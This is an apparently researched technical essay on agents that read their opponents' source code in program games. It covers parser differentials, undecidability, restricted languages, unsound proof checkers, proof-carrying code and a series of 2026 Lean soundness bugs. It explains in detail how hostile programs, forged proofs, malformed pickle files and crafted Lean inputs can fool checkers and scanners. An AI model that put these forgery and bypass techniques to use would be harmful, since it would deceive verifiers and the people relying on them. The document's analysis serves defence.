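An agent that analyzes its opponent's source code needs a parser, but the referee runs that code using the interpreter's own parser. The two parsers may be different versions of the same software, or the agent may use a simplified parser or a language model. If they interpret the same text differently, which LangSec researchers call a parser differential, the agent analyzes a different program from the one the referee runs.

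An early example involved website certificates. An attacker applied for a certificate for a name made up of a payment company's address, a null character and the attacker's own domain. The issuing authority read the whole name as a subdomain of the attacker's site. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character and accepted the certificate as the payment company's. Both readings had a basis, since null characters end a string in some programming languages but not in others.

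*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar flaw in Apple's iOS. The system had at least four parsers for the lists of an app's permissions, and they differed on where malformed comments began and ended. An app's author could write permissions that one parser skipped as a comment and another treated as real. In a different product, a check for forbidden file paths assumed that each path contained a single slash. A path with two slashes passed the check, and later code ignored the extra slash.

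The same mistake affects tools built to inspect code. Several research groups wrote filters that parse a database query and compare its structure with a set of permitted structures. Sassaman and colleagues found that many of these filters used a different grammar from the database they protected. Their own filter, Dejector, reuses the PostgreSQL database's grammar. This removes the mismatch but ties the filter to one revision of the parser, so every update to the database requires a new filter.

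Python's pickle format is the closest parallel to an agent that reads source code. A pickle file is a small program whose instructions rebuild a saved object, but they can also run arbitrary code. Many people share machine-learning models in this format, so hosting sites such as Hugging Face scan the files for dangerous instructions. Python comes with three pickle readers, and no official specification defines which is correct when they interpret a file differently. Two of them load files, while the third, which the public scanners rely on, only lists a file's instructions.

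In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) generated random files from their best reconstruction of the format's rules, gave each file to all three readers and compared the results. They ran the test for a week, then for 12 hours with larger inputs. They found 14 discrepancies, each within ten minutes of the start of a run, and all of them could be triggered by files of five instructions or fewer.

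Four of the discrepancies were critical because the scanners' reader stopped with an error on a file that at least one of the loaders accepted. In one case, the loaders accepted base-16 numbers but the scanners' reader expected base 10. Applegate and Kellas built a file that began with a base-16 number, followed by a forbidden command. The scanner Picklescan printed an error message and then a summary that listed no infected files, but the command ran when Python loaded the file.

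A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the code by hand also found 14 discrepancies, ten of which the automated test had also found. One of the other four would let a file past scanners too, but the random tests missed it because they never produced the very large number it required. By publication, Python's maintainers had released fixes for six of the 14 discrepancies the automated test found, including three of the four critical ones. They decided some of the others weren't worth fixing.

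All four critical cases depend on how the scanner treats an error. Picklescan reported no infection in a file it had failed to read. An agent that defects whenever it cannot parse its opponent's code would reject such a file, so the attacker would gain nothing. But it would also reject an honest cooperator whose code uses a feature that the interpreter's parser supports and the agent's parser does not.

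Defecting on errors doesn't protect against two parsers that both finish but produce different results from the same input. PickleFuzzer found only one such disagreement, between the two loaders, and it was harmless. This is weak evidence that such disagreements are rare, because Applegate and Kellas compared the scanners' reader with the loaders only on whether it raised an error. Their test could not find a file that the scanners' reader parsed incorrectly without raising an error.

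A referee can remove this class of attack by parsing each program once and giving the resulting structure to both the interpreter and the opposing agent. The 2013 tournament came close to this design. Its entries received their opponents as nested lists that Scheme had already parsed, without comments or spacing. Each entry still had to determine what the names in those lists referred to and what the program would do.

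### What no recognition routine can decide

With a perfect parser, the agent can read the opponent's instructions accurately but may still not know what they will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no routine can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has it. "Cooperates with me" is such a property, because a program that always cooperates has it and a program that always defects lacks it.

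Suppose a routine always finishes and correctly decides whether an opponent's program will cooperate. For any program q, we can write a new program that runs q, ignores the result and then returns C. This new program cooperates if q halts and otherwise never returns. The routine's verdict on it would therefore show whether q halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every q, so no such routine can exist.

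A hostile author can produce an error more directly, because the agent's code is public. Let `agent_accepts` be a copy of the agent's own recognition routine:

```
Contrarian(opponent_source):
    if agent_accepts(own_source):
        return D
    return C
```

Contrarian defects if the agent's routine accepts it and cooperates if the routine rejects it. Any routine that always finishes and makes no random choices is therefore wrong about Contrarian. The argument applies even to languages that aren't general-purpose, as long as a program can include the agent's routine, apply it to the program's own text and reverse the answer.

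But the attacker gains nothing from this against a careful agent. DupocBot can't find a valid proof that Contrarian cooperates, since finding one would make Contrarian defect. DupocBot therefore defects and Contrarian cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and the attacker gets 0. Rice's theorem guarantees that some errors will occur, but the agent's author can design it so that they are all false rejections.

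Sassaman and colleagues call a parser sound if it accepts only strings in its language, complete if it accepts all of them, and terminating if it always halts. If the language is "all programs that cooperate with me", no routine can have all three properties. In *Seventy Years of Parsing*, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith distinguish a decider, which always answers yes or no, from a recognizer, which says yes to every valid input but may run forever on an invalid one. An agent in a game has to return an action, so it needs a decider. It can stay sound by giving up completeness, as CliqueBot and DupocBot do to very different degrees.

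Limits on an opponent's length or running time can make the question decidable despite the theorem, but answering it may still be impractical. There are finitely many programs of up to a million characters, so a table with the correct verdict on each of them exists in principle. Lucas and colleagues make the same observation about real file formats, most of which are technically finite, and add that the tables would have more entries than the universe has atoms. If the opponent has a time limit, the agent could run it until that limit. But an agent with the same limit would have no time left for anything else, and if the opponent also runs the agent, neither may finish.

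### Restricting the language

The alternative is to admit only programs written in a language for which the question can be answered, such as Tennenholtz's language without loops. A simple grammar is not enough. Scheme's syntax consists of nested brackets, which a deterministic parser handles easily, yet Scheme programs can compute anything any other program can.

LangSec's own papers sometimes blur this distinction. In *The Halting Problems*, Sassaman and colleagues call it hopeless to validate SQL, the standard database query language, because a recursive feature made it capable of arbitrary computation. But their other 2011 paper notes that three major databases parse SQL with deterministic grammars. A parser can still decide whether a query is well formed, but it can no longer decide in general what the query will do. An agent needs to know what its opponent's program will do, not just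 whether it is well formed.

O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, takes both syntax and computing power into account. CBCL (Common Business Communication Language) is a language for messages between software agents. It has eight built-in message types, such as `tell` and `ask`, and agents can define new types and send the definitions to each other. A definition is a template that translates a new message into built-in ones. A group of definitions forms a dialect, and an agent that receives a dialect installs it only if it obeys three rules:

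- No template may refer to itself, either directly or through other templates.
- The dialect must declare limits on its use of resources. These can be at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking.
- No dialect may redefine a built-in message type.

Each message in a dialect must start with the dialect's name, which determines the rules the parser applies. O'Connor proved in Lean that the language stays deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs, and that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. A separate, faster implementation in Rust has no such proof, but O'Connor tests it against the parser extracted from the Lean proofs. In tests, the software rejected hostile dialects with an ordinary error. One of them contained a redefinition of `tell`, and another expanded into copies of itself.

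Similar rules would repair the 117-character test, which fails because later text can override the opening. CBCL's parser rejects anything left over after the end of a message, and its third rule protects the meaning of the basic words. A language for game-playing programs could reserve a place for the opening, forbid redefinitions and make the opening's decision final. Programs with the same opening could then cooperate safely even if the rest of their code differed.

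CBCL's guarantees cover only reading and expanding messages, so they do not solve the agent's problem. An agent can parse a promise to cooperate correctly, and the sender can still defect. For a program game, the restricted text has to be the program that chooses the action.

Programs can also disagree about how to read a simple format if its specification has gaps. Wallach notes that JSON, a widely used data format, does not define what happens when the same key appears twice. If players submitted their strategies in JSON, a player could list the response to cooperators twice, first as C and then as D. An agent that used the first entry would predict C against a cooperator, but the program would play D if the referee used the second.

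### Would useful opponents still fit?

The main objection to a restricted language is that it excludes opponents worth cooperating with. O'Connor lists things that CBCL's templates cannot express, such as adding up the items on an invoice, flattening a list nested to any depth, or checking that a reply belongs to an earlier message. Programs that read each other need such abilities. A context-free grammar cannot even describe the set of all pairs of identical texts, although an agent can easily compare an opponent's source code with one fixed text.

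Experience with file formats supports the objection. Wallach wrote on a slide that context-free grammars "can't describe actual formats". Lucas and colleagues note that the classic parsing methods cannot handle length fields, a common feature in which a number gives the amount of data that follows. O'Connor offers some counterevidence in five example dialects, for uses such as farming, email and transfers of digital assets, which define 37 message types within the rules. But they were written as examples for CBCL, so they don't show how much of what agents already send each other would fit those rules.

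Developers have been slow to adopt restrictions even where they are possible. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, developers had made little use of LangSec and nobody had studied whether its tools were easy to use. At LangSec (2026), the field's annual workshop, Brady and Smith presented a method for placing fewer checks in a program, because checking inputs at every function slows software enough to deter people from doing it.

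In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, an agent that refuses to cooperate with any program outside the restricted language loses a point against each honest outsider that predicts the refusal, and saves a point against each hostile one that would have fooled a more permissive routine. The restriction therefore raises the agent's total score if such hostile programs outnumber honest cooperators that need the larger language. Both numbers are likely to change, because anyone can submit a successful attack once it is public, and programmers can often rewrite honest programs to fit the restricted language.

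The restriction can also be much looser than CBCL's. If a language allows loops only when the program states in advance how often they will run, every program in it halts. Such a language excludes far fewer opponents than a ban on loops does. DupocBot, for example, can be written in it because it searches a fixed number of texts. Contrarian can be written in it too, so agents in the language still can't all judge each other correctly. A reader that is always right about programs in the language has to be written in a more powerful one.

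An agent can also let opponents use any language that its proof system covers, but require each to submit a formal proof, written in a restricted language, that its program cooperates. The agent then only has to check the proof, whereas DupocBot has to search for one. It can accept a cooperator with unusual code as long as the author can prove that the program cooperates. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the agent may reject any program that comes without a valid proof. However, the proof checker has to process a second text written by the opponent, and malformed proof files have made real checkers accept false statements.

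## What an unsound proof checker does to an agent that relies on proofs

The theorems about DupocBot assume a sound proof checker, but a deployed agent has to run real software on text that its opponent helped to write. The agent's definition determines what damage a faulty checker would do. The closest practical experience comes from proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s for running programs from untrusted sources.

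### From source code to verdict

Formal proofs are about mathematical objects, so the agent must first turn its opponent's source code into one. Duclaux and colleagues turn each program into a whole number. They combine two numbers x and y into (x + y)² + y, from which anyone can recover both. For example, 2 and 3 give 28. Since 28 lies between 5² and 6², x + y must be 5, and y is 28 − 5² = 3. They repeat this step to pack all the parts of a program into one number.

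In this system, the claim has the form "program p, run on program d, halts with output C". The agent then builds it by putting the opponent's number in place of p and its own in place of d. It also needs a proof, either from its own search or from the opponent's author. Finally, the checker tests whether the text is a valid proof of that claim.

| Step | What the opponent controls if the agent searches | What the opponent controls if it supplies the proof |
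|---|---|---|
| Encode the source | the whole source | the whole source |
| Build the claim | the part that describes its own program | the part that describes its own program |
| Obtain a proof | only how long a proof has to be | the whole proof |
| Check the proof | its code, which is part of the claim | its code and the proof |

DupocBot searches for its own proofs. The theorem about mutual cooperation holds whatever order it tries them in, and Critch and colleagues point out that two copies would finish in a fraction of a second if the search started with the right proof. Accepting a supplied proof amounts to letting the opponent's programmer choose the first text to try. This is safe if the checker is sound, because a bad proof fails, but if the checker is faulty, the programmer can write a text that exploits the fault.

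Searching for proofs itself gives the agent only limited protection. An exhaustive search tries every text up to the limit k, including any forgery an attacker could have sent, although in practice it would take far too long to reach one. A cleverer search might find one sooner. In July 2026 the kernel of Lean (the small core that does the final check of a proof) accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The security site Openwall (2026) quotes a comment by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, that AIs are very good at exploiting such bugs. An agent that uses a language model to look for proofs might therefore find a forgery even if its opponent never sends one.

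### One contradiction is enough

Every statement follows from a contradiction. If a checker accepts a proof of False that is m characters long, adding a final step of c characters turns it into an accepted proof of any claim. Suppose m is 300 and c is 200. A DupocBot with a limit of 500 characters or more can then "prove" that any opponent cooperates. If its search is exhaustive, it cooperates even with DefectBot, which always defects, and gets 0 instead of 1. This happens even though DefectBot contains no code designed to exploit the flaw.

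The extra length c is only roughly constant. Critch and colleagues' claim refers to the opponent by a short name, so c stays the same however long the opponent's program is. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, the claim contains the program's number. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so c grows with the program.

The forged part of a proof can be very short. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. By comparison, Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem took 13 million lines.

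An unsound checker makes it harder to choose k. With a sound checker, raising k lets DupocBot recognise more cooperators and never makes it accept a defector. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate only if k is large enough, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that such a k exists without computing it. With an unsound checker, any opponent can exploit an exhaustive DupocBot once k reaches m + c. If honest proofs of cooperation are longer than the forgery, any k large enough to admit them also admits the forgery.

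The same flaw has the opposite effect on CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It now finds such a proof for every opponent, so it defects against all of them, including programs that would have cooperated with it.

With equal limits and a sound checker, DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates. An unsound checker can also reverse this result. Duclaux and colleagues prove the result by first showing that the two agents must choose opposite actions. Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. Soundness then rules out the case in which DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. If both agents can find a proof of False within their limits, that case occurs, and DupocBot gets 0 while CupodBot gets 3.

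One forged proof about one opponent can be enough to forge proofs about all the others, provided that the checker lets a proof reuse statements it has already accepted. Suppose the checker accepts a forged proof that a program will cooperate, when the program in fact halts and defects. Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that halts, so there is also a valid proof that the program defects. Together the two proofs yield False, from which any statement follows. A bug that works only for a single complete file would do less harm, because other proofs could not reuse the forged result.

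A proof system can also be unsound without containing a contradiction. One example is Peano arithmetic with an added axiom falsely stating that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot, their version of DupocBot without a length limit, can use this system and still cooperate with a FairBot that uses a sound one. With this system, FairBot will never mistake a program that halts and defects for a cooperator, because a proof that such a program cooperates would produce a contradiction. But FairBot will cooperate with an opponent that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and cooperates once it finds one. The false axiom implies that the search will succeed, when in fact the opponent searches forever.

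### When forging pays

Suppose an agent accepts supplied proofs, and a defector sends it a forged proof that passes with probability q. If the proof passes, the agent cooperates and the defector gets 3. If it fails, both defect and the defector gets 1. On average, the defector gets 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Honest cooperation would give it 2, so forging is better when q is greater than 1/2. Above that value, two agents that accept each other's proofs are no longer a program equilibrium, because either programmer would gain by switching to a forger.

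For other payoffs, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Forging beats honest cooperation when

q > (R − P) / (T − P).

The same formula gives the largest safe ε for the ε-grounded FairBot, since there too a defector meets cooperation with a fixed probability.

The threshold matters only to an author who could have cooperated honestly. If the agent would reject the author's program anyway, defecting openly yields 1 and forging yields 1 + 2q, so forging is better even when q is small. A referee could deter some forgers by fining anyone whose proof fails. With a fine of F, the threshold for an author who could have cooperated rises to (1 + F) / (2 + F), which is 2/3 for a fine of 1 and 9/10 for a fine of 8. No fine deters an author whose forgery is certain to pass, and the referee would also fine honest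 authors who make a mistake in their proofs.

An attacker who has the agent's code can test a forgery in private. Unless the checker behaves randomly, the attacker then knows whether the forgery will pass, so q is either 0 or 1. It falls between them when the attacker is unsure which version of the checker the agent will run. Lean's developers fixed the bug described by Trail of Bits in 4.34.0-rc1, a preliminary release. If more than half of Lean-based agents still ran an affected version, an attacker who had a working forgery but didn't know an agent's version would do better to forge than to cooperate.

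An agent that accepts supplied proofs gets 1 − q on average against a forger, whereas it would get 1 if it refused them all. It gains a point from each honest cooperator that it could recognise only from a supplied proof and that would otherwise have defected in return. Accepting proofs is therefore worthwhile as long as there are more than q such cooperators for every forger.

### Proof-carrying code

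George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposes that anyone who sends a program to an untrusting host should also send a proof that it is safe to run. The host first publishes a safety policy, which includes the rules that proofs may use. The sender then uses software called a verification-condition generator to produce a formula that implies the program is safe, and proves that formula. The host runs the same generator on the program and checks the proof against the resulting formula, so the sender can't substitute a different one.

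Necula's main example is a machine-language routine that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the routine reads only the memory it is allowed to and returns an integer. This claim is weaker than "this program will cooperate", but the host is in much the same position as an agent that accepts supplied proofs.

Necula considered the method safe against tampering because most changes to the program or the proof make the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the changed program is also safe. This argument holds only if the checker is correct and the safety policy is sound. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, a later paper on the same problem, describes a bug in the checker as a potential security hole, because the host does not trust the sender.

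The company Cedilla Systems extended the method to Java, in a system that Colby, Lee and Necula describe in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*. Its compiler, Special J, relied on a false typing rule that went unnoticed for more than three years. League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, shows how an attacker could exploit it:

- Each Java object points to a table of its class's methods. To call a method on object x, the compiled program fetches the method from x's table and passes x to it.
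- The faulty rule also let the program pass a different object, y, as long as x and y had the same declared class.
- Objects with the same declared class can belong to different subclasses. In League's example, x holds the address of an array, and its method writes to that array. In the same position, y holds an ordinary integer.
- When the method receives y, it treats the integer as an address and writes to that part of memory.

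The attacker controls where the program writes by choosing the integer. The checking software could work correctly and still accept the program, because the proof follows the rules and one of the rules is false.

*Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* counts about 26,000 lines of code that a host has to trust in one of Necula's systems. The generator has 23,000 lines, the proof checker has 1,400, and the typing rules, where League found the flaw in Special J, have only 700.

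In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) proposed removing both the generator and the built-in typing rules. The host instead uses ordinary mathematical logic to define what each machine instruction does. A sender must prove any typing rule it uses from those definitions, which is impossible for a false rule like the one in Special J. The host still has to trust a small proof checker, the safety policy and the instruction definitions. The definitions took about 1,600 lines for a large part of the Sparc instruction set. In a later design, described in *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators*, Necula and Schneck kept a generator but reduced the part of it that the host must trust.

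### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Appel also warned that a bug in the generator would lead both sides to prove and check the wrong formula. The proof can then be valid without showing that the program is safe. Modern tools have this risk too. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan note in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that people have found soundness bugs in both the verifier and the compiler for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. They built replacements for both that cover part of the language, and proved them correct.

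The specification, the formal description of what a program should do, can also contain mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two bugs in the mathematical specification that the proofs for the cryptographic library libcrux relied on, as part of a dispute with the library's developers.

A source-reading agent could prove the wrong statement in several ways, and a hostile author could look for any of them:

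- **Arithmetic.** Necula's example ignores what happens when a sum is too large for the machine to store. Suppose an opponent sets n to the largest number the machine can hold and cooperates only if n + 1 is greater than n. In ordinary arithmetic it provably cooperates. On a machine where the sum wraps round to the smallest number, it defects. Appel's definitions can include this wrapping.
- **Halting.** Necula's theorem about a program's result applies only if the program finishes. A proof that "if the opponent halts, it returns C" exists for some programs that never halt.
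- **Time limits.** Duclaux and colleagues' claim is that the opponent eventually returns C, however long this takes. A referee may stop it earlier. Under the rules of the 2013 tournament, an opponent that ran out of time against a cooperating agent got 2 and the agent got 0. The opponent would lose nothing compared with cooperating, and would gain two points on the agent in the ranking.
- **Input.** The claim describes what the opponent does when it receives the agent's source code. If the agent's stored copy differs by a single space from the text the referee hands over, an opponent can cooperate with the stored copy and defect against the real one.
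- **Names.** If the agent's software puts the opponent's code and the claim in the same file, the code may be able to redefine C or the equals sign and so make the claim trivially true.

A proof can also be about the wrong program. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that receives a list of possible opponents with probabilities instead of its opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative have a large enough total probability. This agent is exploitable even with a sound proof system, because its real opponent may not be one of the programs it proved cooperative.

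These errors do less damage than an accepted proof of False. DupocBot would still recognise DefectBot as a defector, and only a program that exploits the particular mismatch would fool it. But these errors are harder to detect, because the proof itself contains no error. An agent should at least build the claim itself, as Necula's host does. A participant in the forum discussion *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* takes a similar precaution with AI-written proofs, by writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible.

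### What the Lean formalizations prove

In 2026 researchers began to check the theory of proof-based agents in Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs and all 45 pairings among them, including each program against itself. The researchers proved the outcomes by hand, and an automated pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 again on its own. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) credits Duclaux and colleagues with this kind of work. Their later paper goes much further, with about 159,000 lines of Lean.

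Duclaux and colleagues prove again that DupocBot is never exploited, but instead of assuming that their proof system is sound, they prove it by showing that its axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers. Critch and colleagues' argument that two DupocBots cooperate had assumed that the work the system needs to verify one of its own proofs is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the work may grow with the 16th power of the length, and show that it is enough for the argument.

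Their work also corrected a mistake about an agent called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large limits, DIMCID defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues had claimed, as an easy example, that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If DIMCID finds a proof of its condition, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the condition true, whatever the opponent does. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the condition therefore exists, and DIMCID finds it. An agent's author can therefore cause false rejections by misjudging a rule, even when the checker has no flaws.

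CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is an exact copy of CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with DupocBot because its search fails. To recognise this, DupocBot needs a proof that the search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit k. If it does not, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

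Language models wrote most of the Lean code. Duclaux and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because Lean's kernel checks every theorem. A reader has to trust the kernel, Lean's three standard axioms, an existing library of logic and ten definitions. The kernel's check is a good reason to accept a proof from a colleague or a language model that is trying to prove the theorem, but a weaker reason to accept one from an opponent, who gains from a kernel bug and may spend months looking for one.

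The theorems also concern idealised agents. In the formalization, DupocBot's search succeeds exactly when a short enough proof exists. No search or checker runs, because a complete search would be impractical. The results therefore hold regardless of bugs in proof-checking software, but they cannot show that a working DupocBot is free of such bugs. In 2022, Critch and colleagues had posed the more practical problem of building DupocBot with an existing proof assistant, such as HOL or Coq (now called Rocq), and having two copies find their proofs and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They conjectured that this is possible, but Duclaux and colleagues' formalization does not settle the question.

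## How proof checkers have been made to accept false statements

In 2026 people and language models found at least ten ways to make the proof assistant Lean, or a tool for double-checking it, accept a false statement. An agent that accepts Lean proofs from its opponents would depend on the same software, so a hostile author could look for the same kinds of flaws. None of the 2026 forgeries targeted an agent that reads source code.

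### From source text to verdict

In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, a much stricter version of what a compiler does when it refuses to add a number to a word. A proof goes through several stages:

1. The author writes the statement and a proof, usually as a series of tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step.
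2. Software called the elaborator runs the tactics, fills in whatever the author left implicit and produces one complete expression. The source can also contain metaprograms, which run at this stage and can construct definitions and proofs of their own.
3. The kernel checks the expression against the rules of Lean's logic and adds the theorem to its list of accepted statements.
4. Lean saves the accepted theorems in an .olean file, which is a copy of the data as it lay in memory. Other projects load this file without checking the proofs again.
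5. A cautious user can recheck the saved proofs. The tool lean4checker loads the .olean file and sends its contents through the kernel a second time. Another tool, lean4export, converts the file to plain text for independent checkers such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust.

This arrangement protects well against honest mistakes, because the kernel rejects any wrong proof that a faulty tactic produces. Hostile authors are harder to stop, because their metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, such code can do anything when it runs, and building a malicious library without protection may compromise the user's system, making any further check meaningless. An agent that builds its opponent's proof file therefore runs the opponent's code before the kernel checks the proof.

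### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. The repaired version, Lean 4.32.2, is also dated 28 July. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) gives the developers' account.

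The bug concerned inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their members. A binary tree, for example, is either a leaf or a node with two smaller trees. An inductive type is nested if its definition places it inside another inductive type, as when each node holds a list of trees. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type and working with that instead.

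- The outer type can take parameters. If none of its constructors uses a certain parameter, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary type.
- The kernel therefore never checked what the author had supplied for the unused parameter.
- An attacker could put a malformed expression there, such as one that reads a field belonging to type C from a value of an unrelated type W.
- Once the kernel had admitted this expression, the attacker could pass off a value of one type as a value of another and derive False.

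League's attack on the Special J compiler relied on a similar confusion, with an integer in place of an address. Lean's elaborator does check these arguments, so triggering the bug required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Brossard (2026) notes in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the resulting theorem depended on no axioms. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the bug also worked against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs.

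Kumar's file also passed an older version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. That version examined the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but did not verify that an expression reading a field from a value named the right type. The expression that Kumar's file hid in the skipped argument had this error. Jeremy Chen had already reported the flaw in nanoda, and the repaired version came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

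De Moura describes the kernel bug as a fault in Lean's implementation, not its theory. He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the forgery needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. Brossard concludes from the same facts that an independent recheck was not enough. Brossard's view is the safer assumption for an agent with public code, because its opponents know which checkers and versions it runs and can wait until all of them have published flaws at the same time that the agent's operator has not yet patched.

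In the advisory of 2 August, Brossard also told users that no stable release contained the fix, although 4.32.2 did. The public vulnerability record, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), appeared on 20 August, more than three weeks after the repair. VulnCheck rated the severity at 6.8 out of 10 and Brossard at 7.1. Both ratings take into account that a victim first has to build or check the malicious file, which makes an attack on an ordinary user less likely. However, an agent that accepts proofs from its opponents builds or checks a file from each of them.

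### Eight soundness bugs in a month

The Collatz bug was the second of eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the kernel and the code around it between 22 July and 21 August 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program already had more direct ways to get false statements accepted, and the bug did not affect Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists three more bugs, one of which could also get a false proof past Comparator unless the user added a checker such as nanoda.

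Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three with the company's internal models and reported them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* explains how all three worked.

One flaw was in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones, so it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After the first two tests, a, b and c were in one group, so the kernel then accepted that a equals c. This result was correct, but it meant that the same comparison could fail early in a proof and succeed later. A crafted input used this inconsistency to obtain an induction principle whose statement did not match its computation rule, and derived False from the mismatch. The repaired kernel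 stores each result only for the pair it tested.

Another bug involved Lean's distinction between propositions and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it forbids extracting data from a proof. If one proof contained the number 0 and another the number 1, extracting the numbers would yield 0 = 1. To enforce the ban, the kernel checks whether an expression's type is a proposition by simplifying the type. When the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not a proposition and did not enforce the ban. Picklescan similarly reported no infection in a file it had failed to read.

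The third flaw was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean counts how many places refer to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so an attacker could create enough references to make it wrap round, and Lean would free an object still in use. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this led to a proof of False. Whether such a forgery succeeds therefore depends on the agent's hardware, which cannot be determined from its source code.

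| Flaw | First repaired release | What still rejected the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variable in a definition with a hidden body | 4.32.1, 22 July | Comparator |
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (Collatz) | 4.32.2, 28 July | up-to-date nanoda |
| Equality answers that depend on earlier questions | 4.33.1, 21 August | nanoda |
| Stuck simplification counted as "not a proposition" | 4.33.1, 21 August | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
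| Overflowing reference counter | 4.33.1, 21 August | nanoda and other checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

The same release raised the required version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The official Linux builds had still used an older version, with bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results. A trusted computing base includes libraries like GMP, which the kernel's developers did not write.

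Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* offers an explanation for much of this. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. For Lean 4, developers extended the kernel with fast arithmetic for large numbers, nested inductive types and a built-in way to read fields, and these additions introduced soundness bugs. The fast arithmetic had caused trouble in January, and the Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types. The built-in way to read fields provided both the expression that fooled nanoda and the means of extracting data from a proof.

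### A malformed number in a stored file

On 4 January 2026 James Hanson posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) relabels the negative integer −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, a type that has no negative members, then uses a metaprogram to pass it to the kernel inside a definition.

The kernel has built-in arithmetic for natural numbers because calculating from their logical definition would be very slow. When given an object that should not exist, the built-in routines returned wrong results. The kernel accepted both that the number was not greater than 2⁶³ − 1 and that it was not less than or equal to 2⁶³ − 1. Every natural number is one or the other, so Fermat's Last Theorem could be proved from the contradiction. The list of axioms used in the proof contained only one axiom, which is standard in Lean.

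lean4checker rechecked the stored file and accepted the proof. So did SafeVerify, which compares a submitted proof with a reference file containing the statement to prove. Both load .olean files, which preserve the malformed number exactly as it was in memory. Comparator first converts the proof to text, where the number appeared as 4,294,967,296, an ordinary number far below 2⁶³ − 1. When Comparator read the text back in, the second comparison gave the opposite result and the proof failed.

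SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours. The tool already had a rule against definitions marked unsafe, such as the one that did the relabelling. But it checked for them only after replaying the file through the kernel, and the replay left them out without warning. The fix moved the check before the replay.

This closed one route, but Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, called the number a red herring in the same discussion. An .olean file can contain pointers (addresses of other data in memory), and Lean follows them without validation. Böving expects a skilled attacker could craft a file whose pointers lead where they should not, and he sees no consistent defence except to stop loading such files. The kernel does not check that the objects it receives were built by the normal means, which keeps it fast for honest users. He suspects that Rocq, an older proof assistant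 with a similar logic, has the same exposure, but nobody in the discussion demonstrated it.

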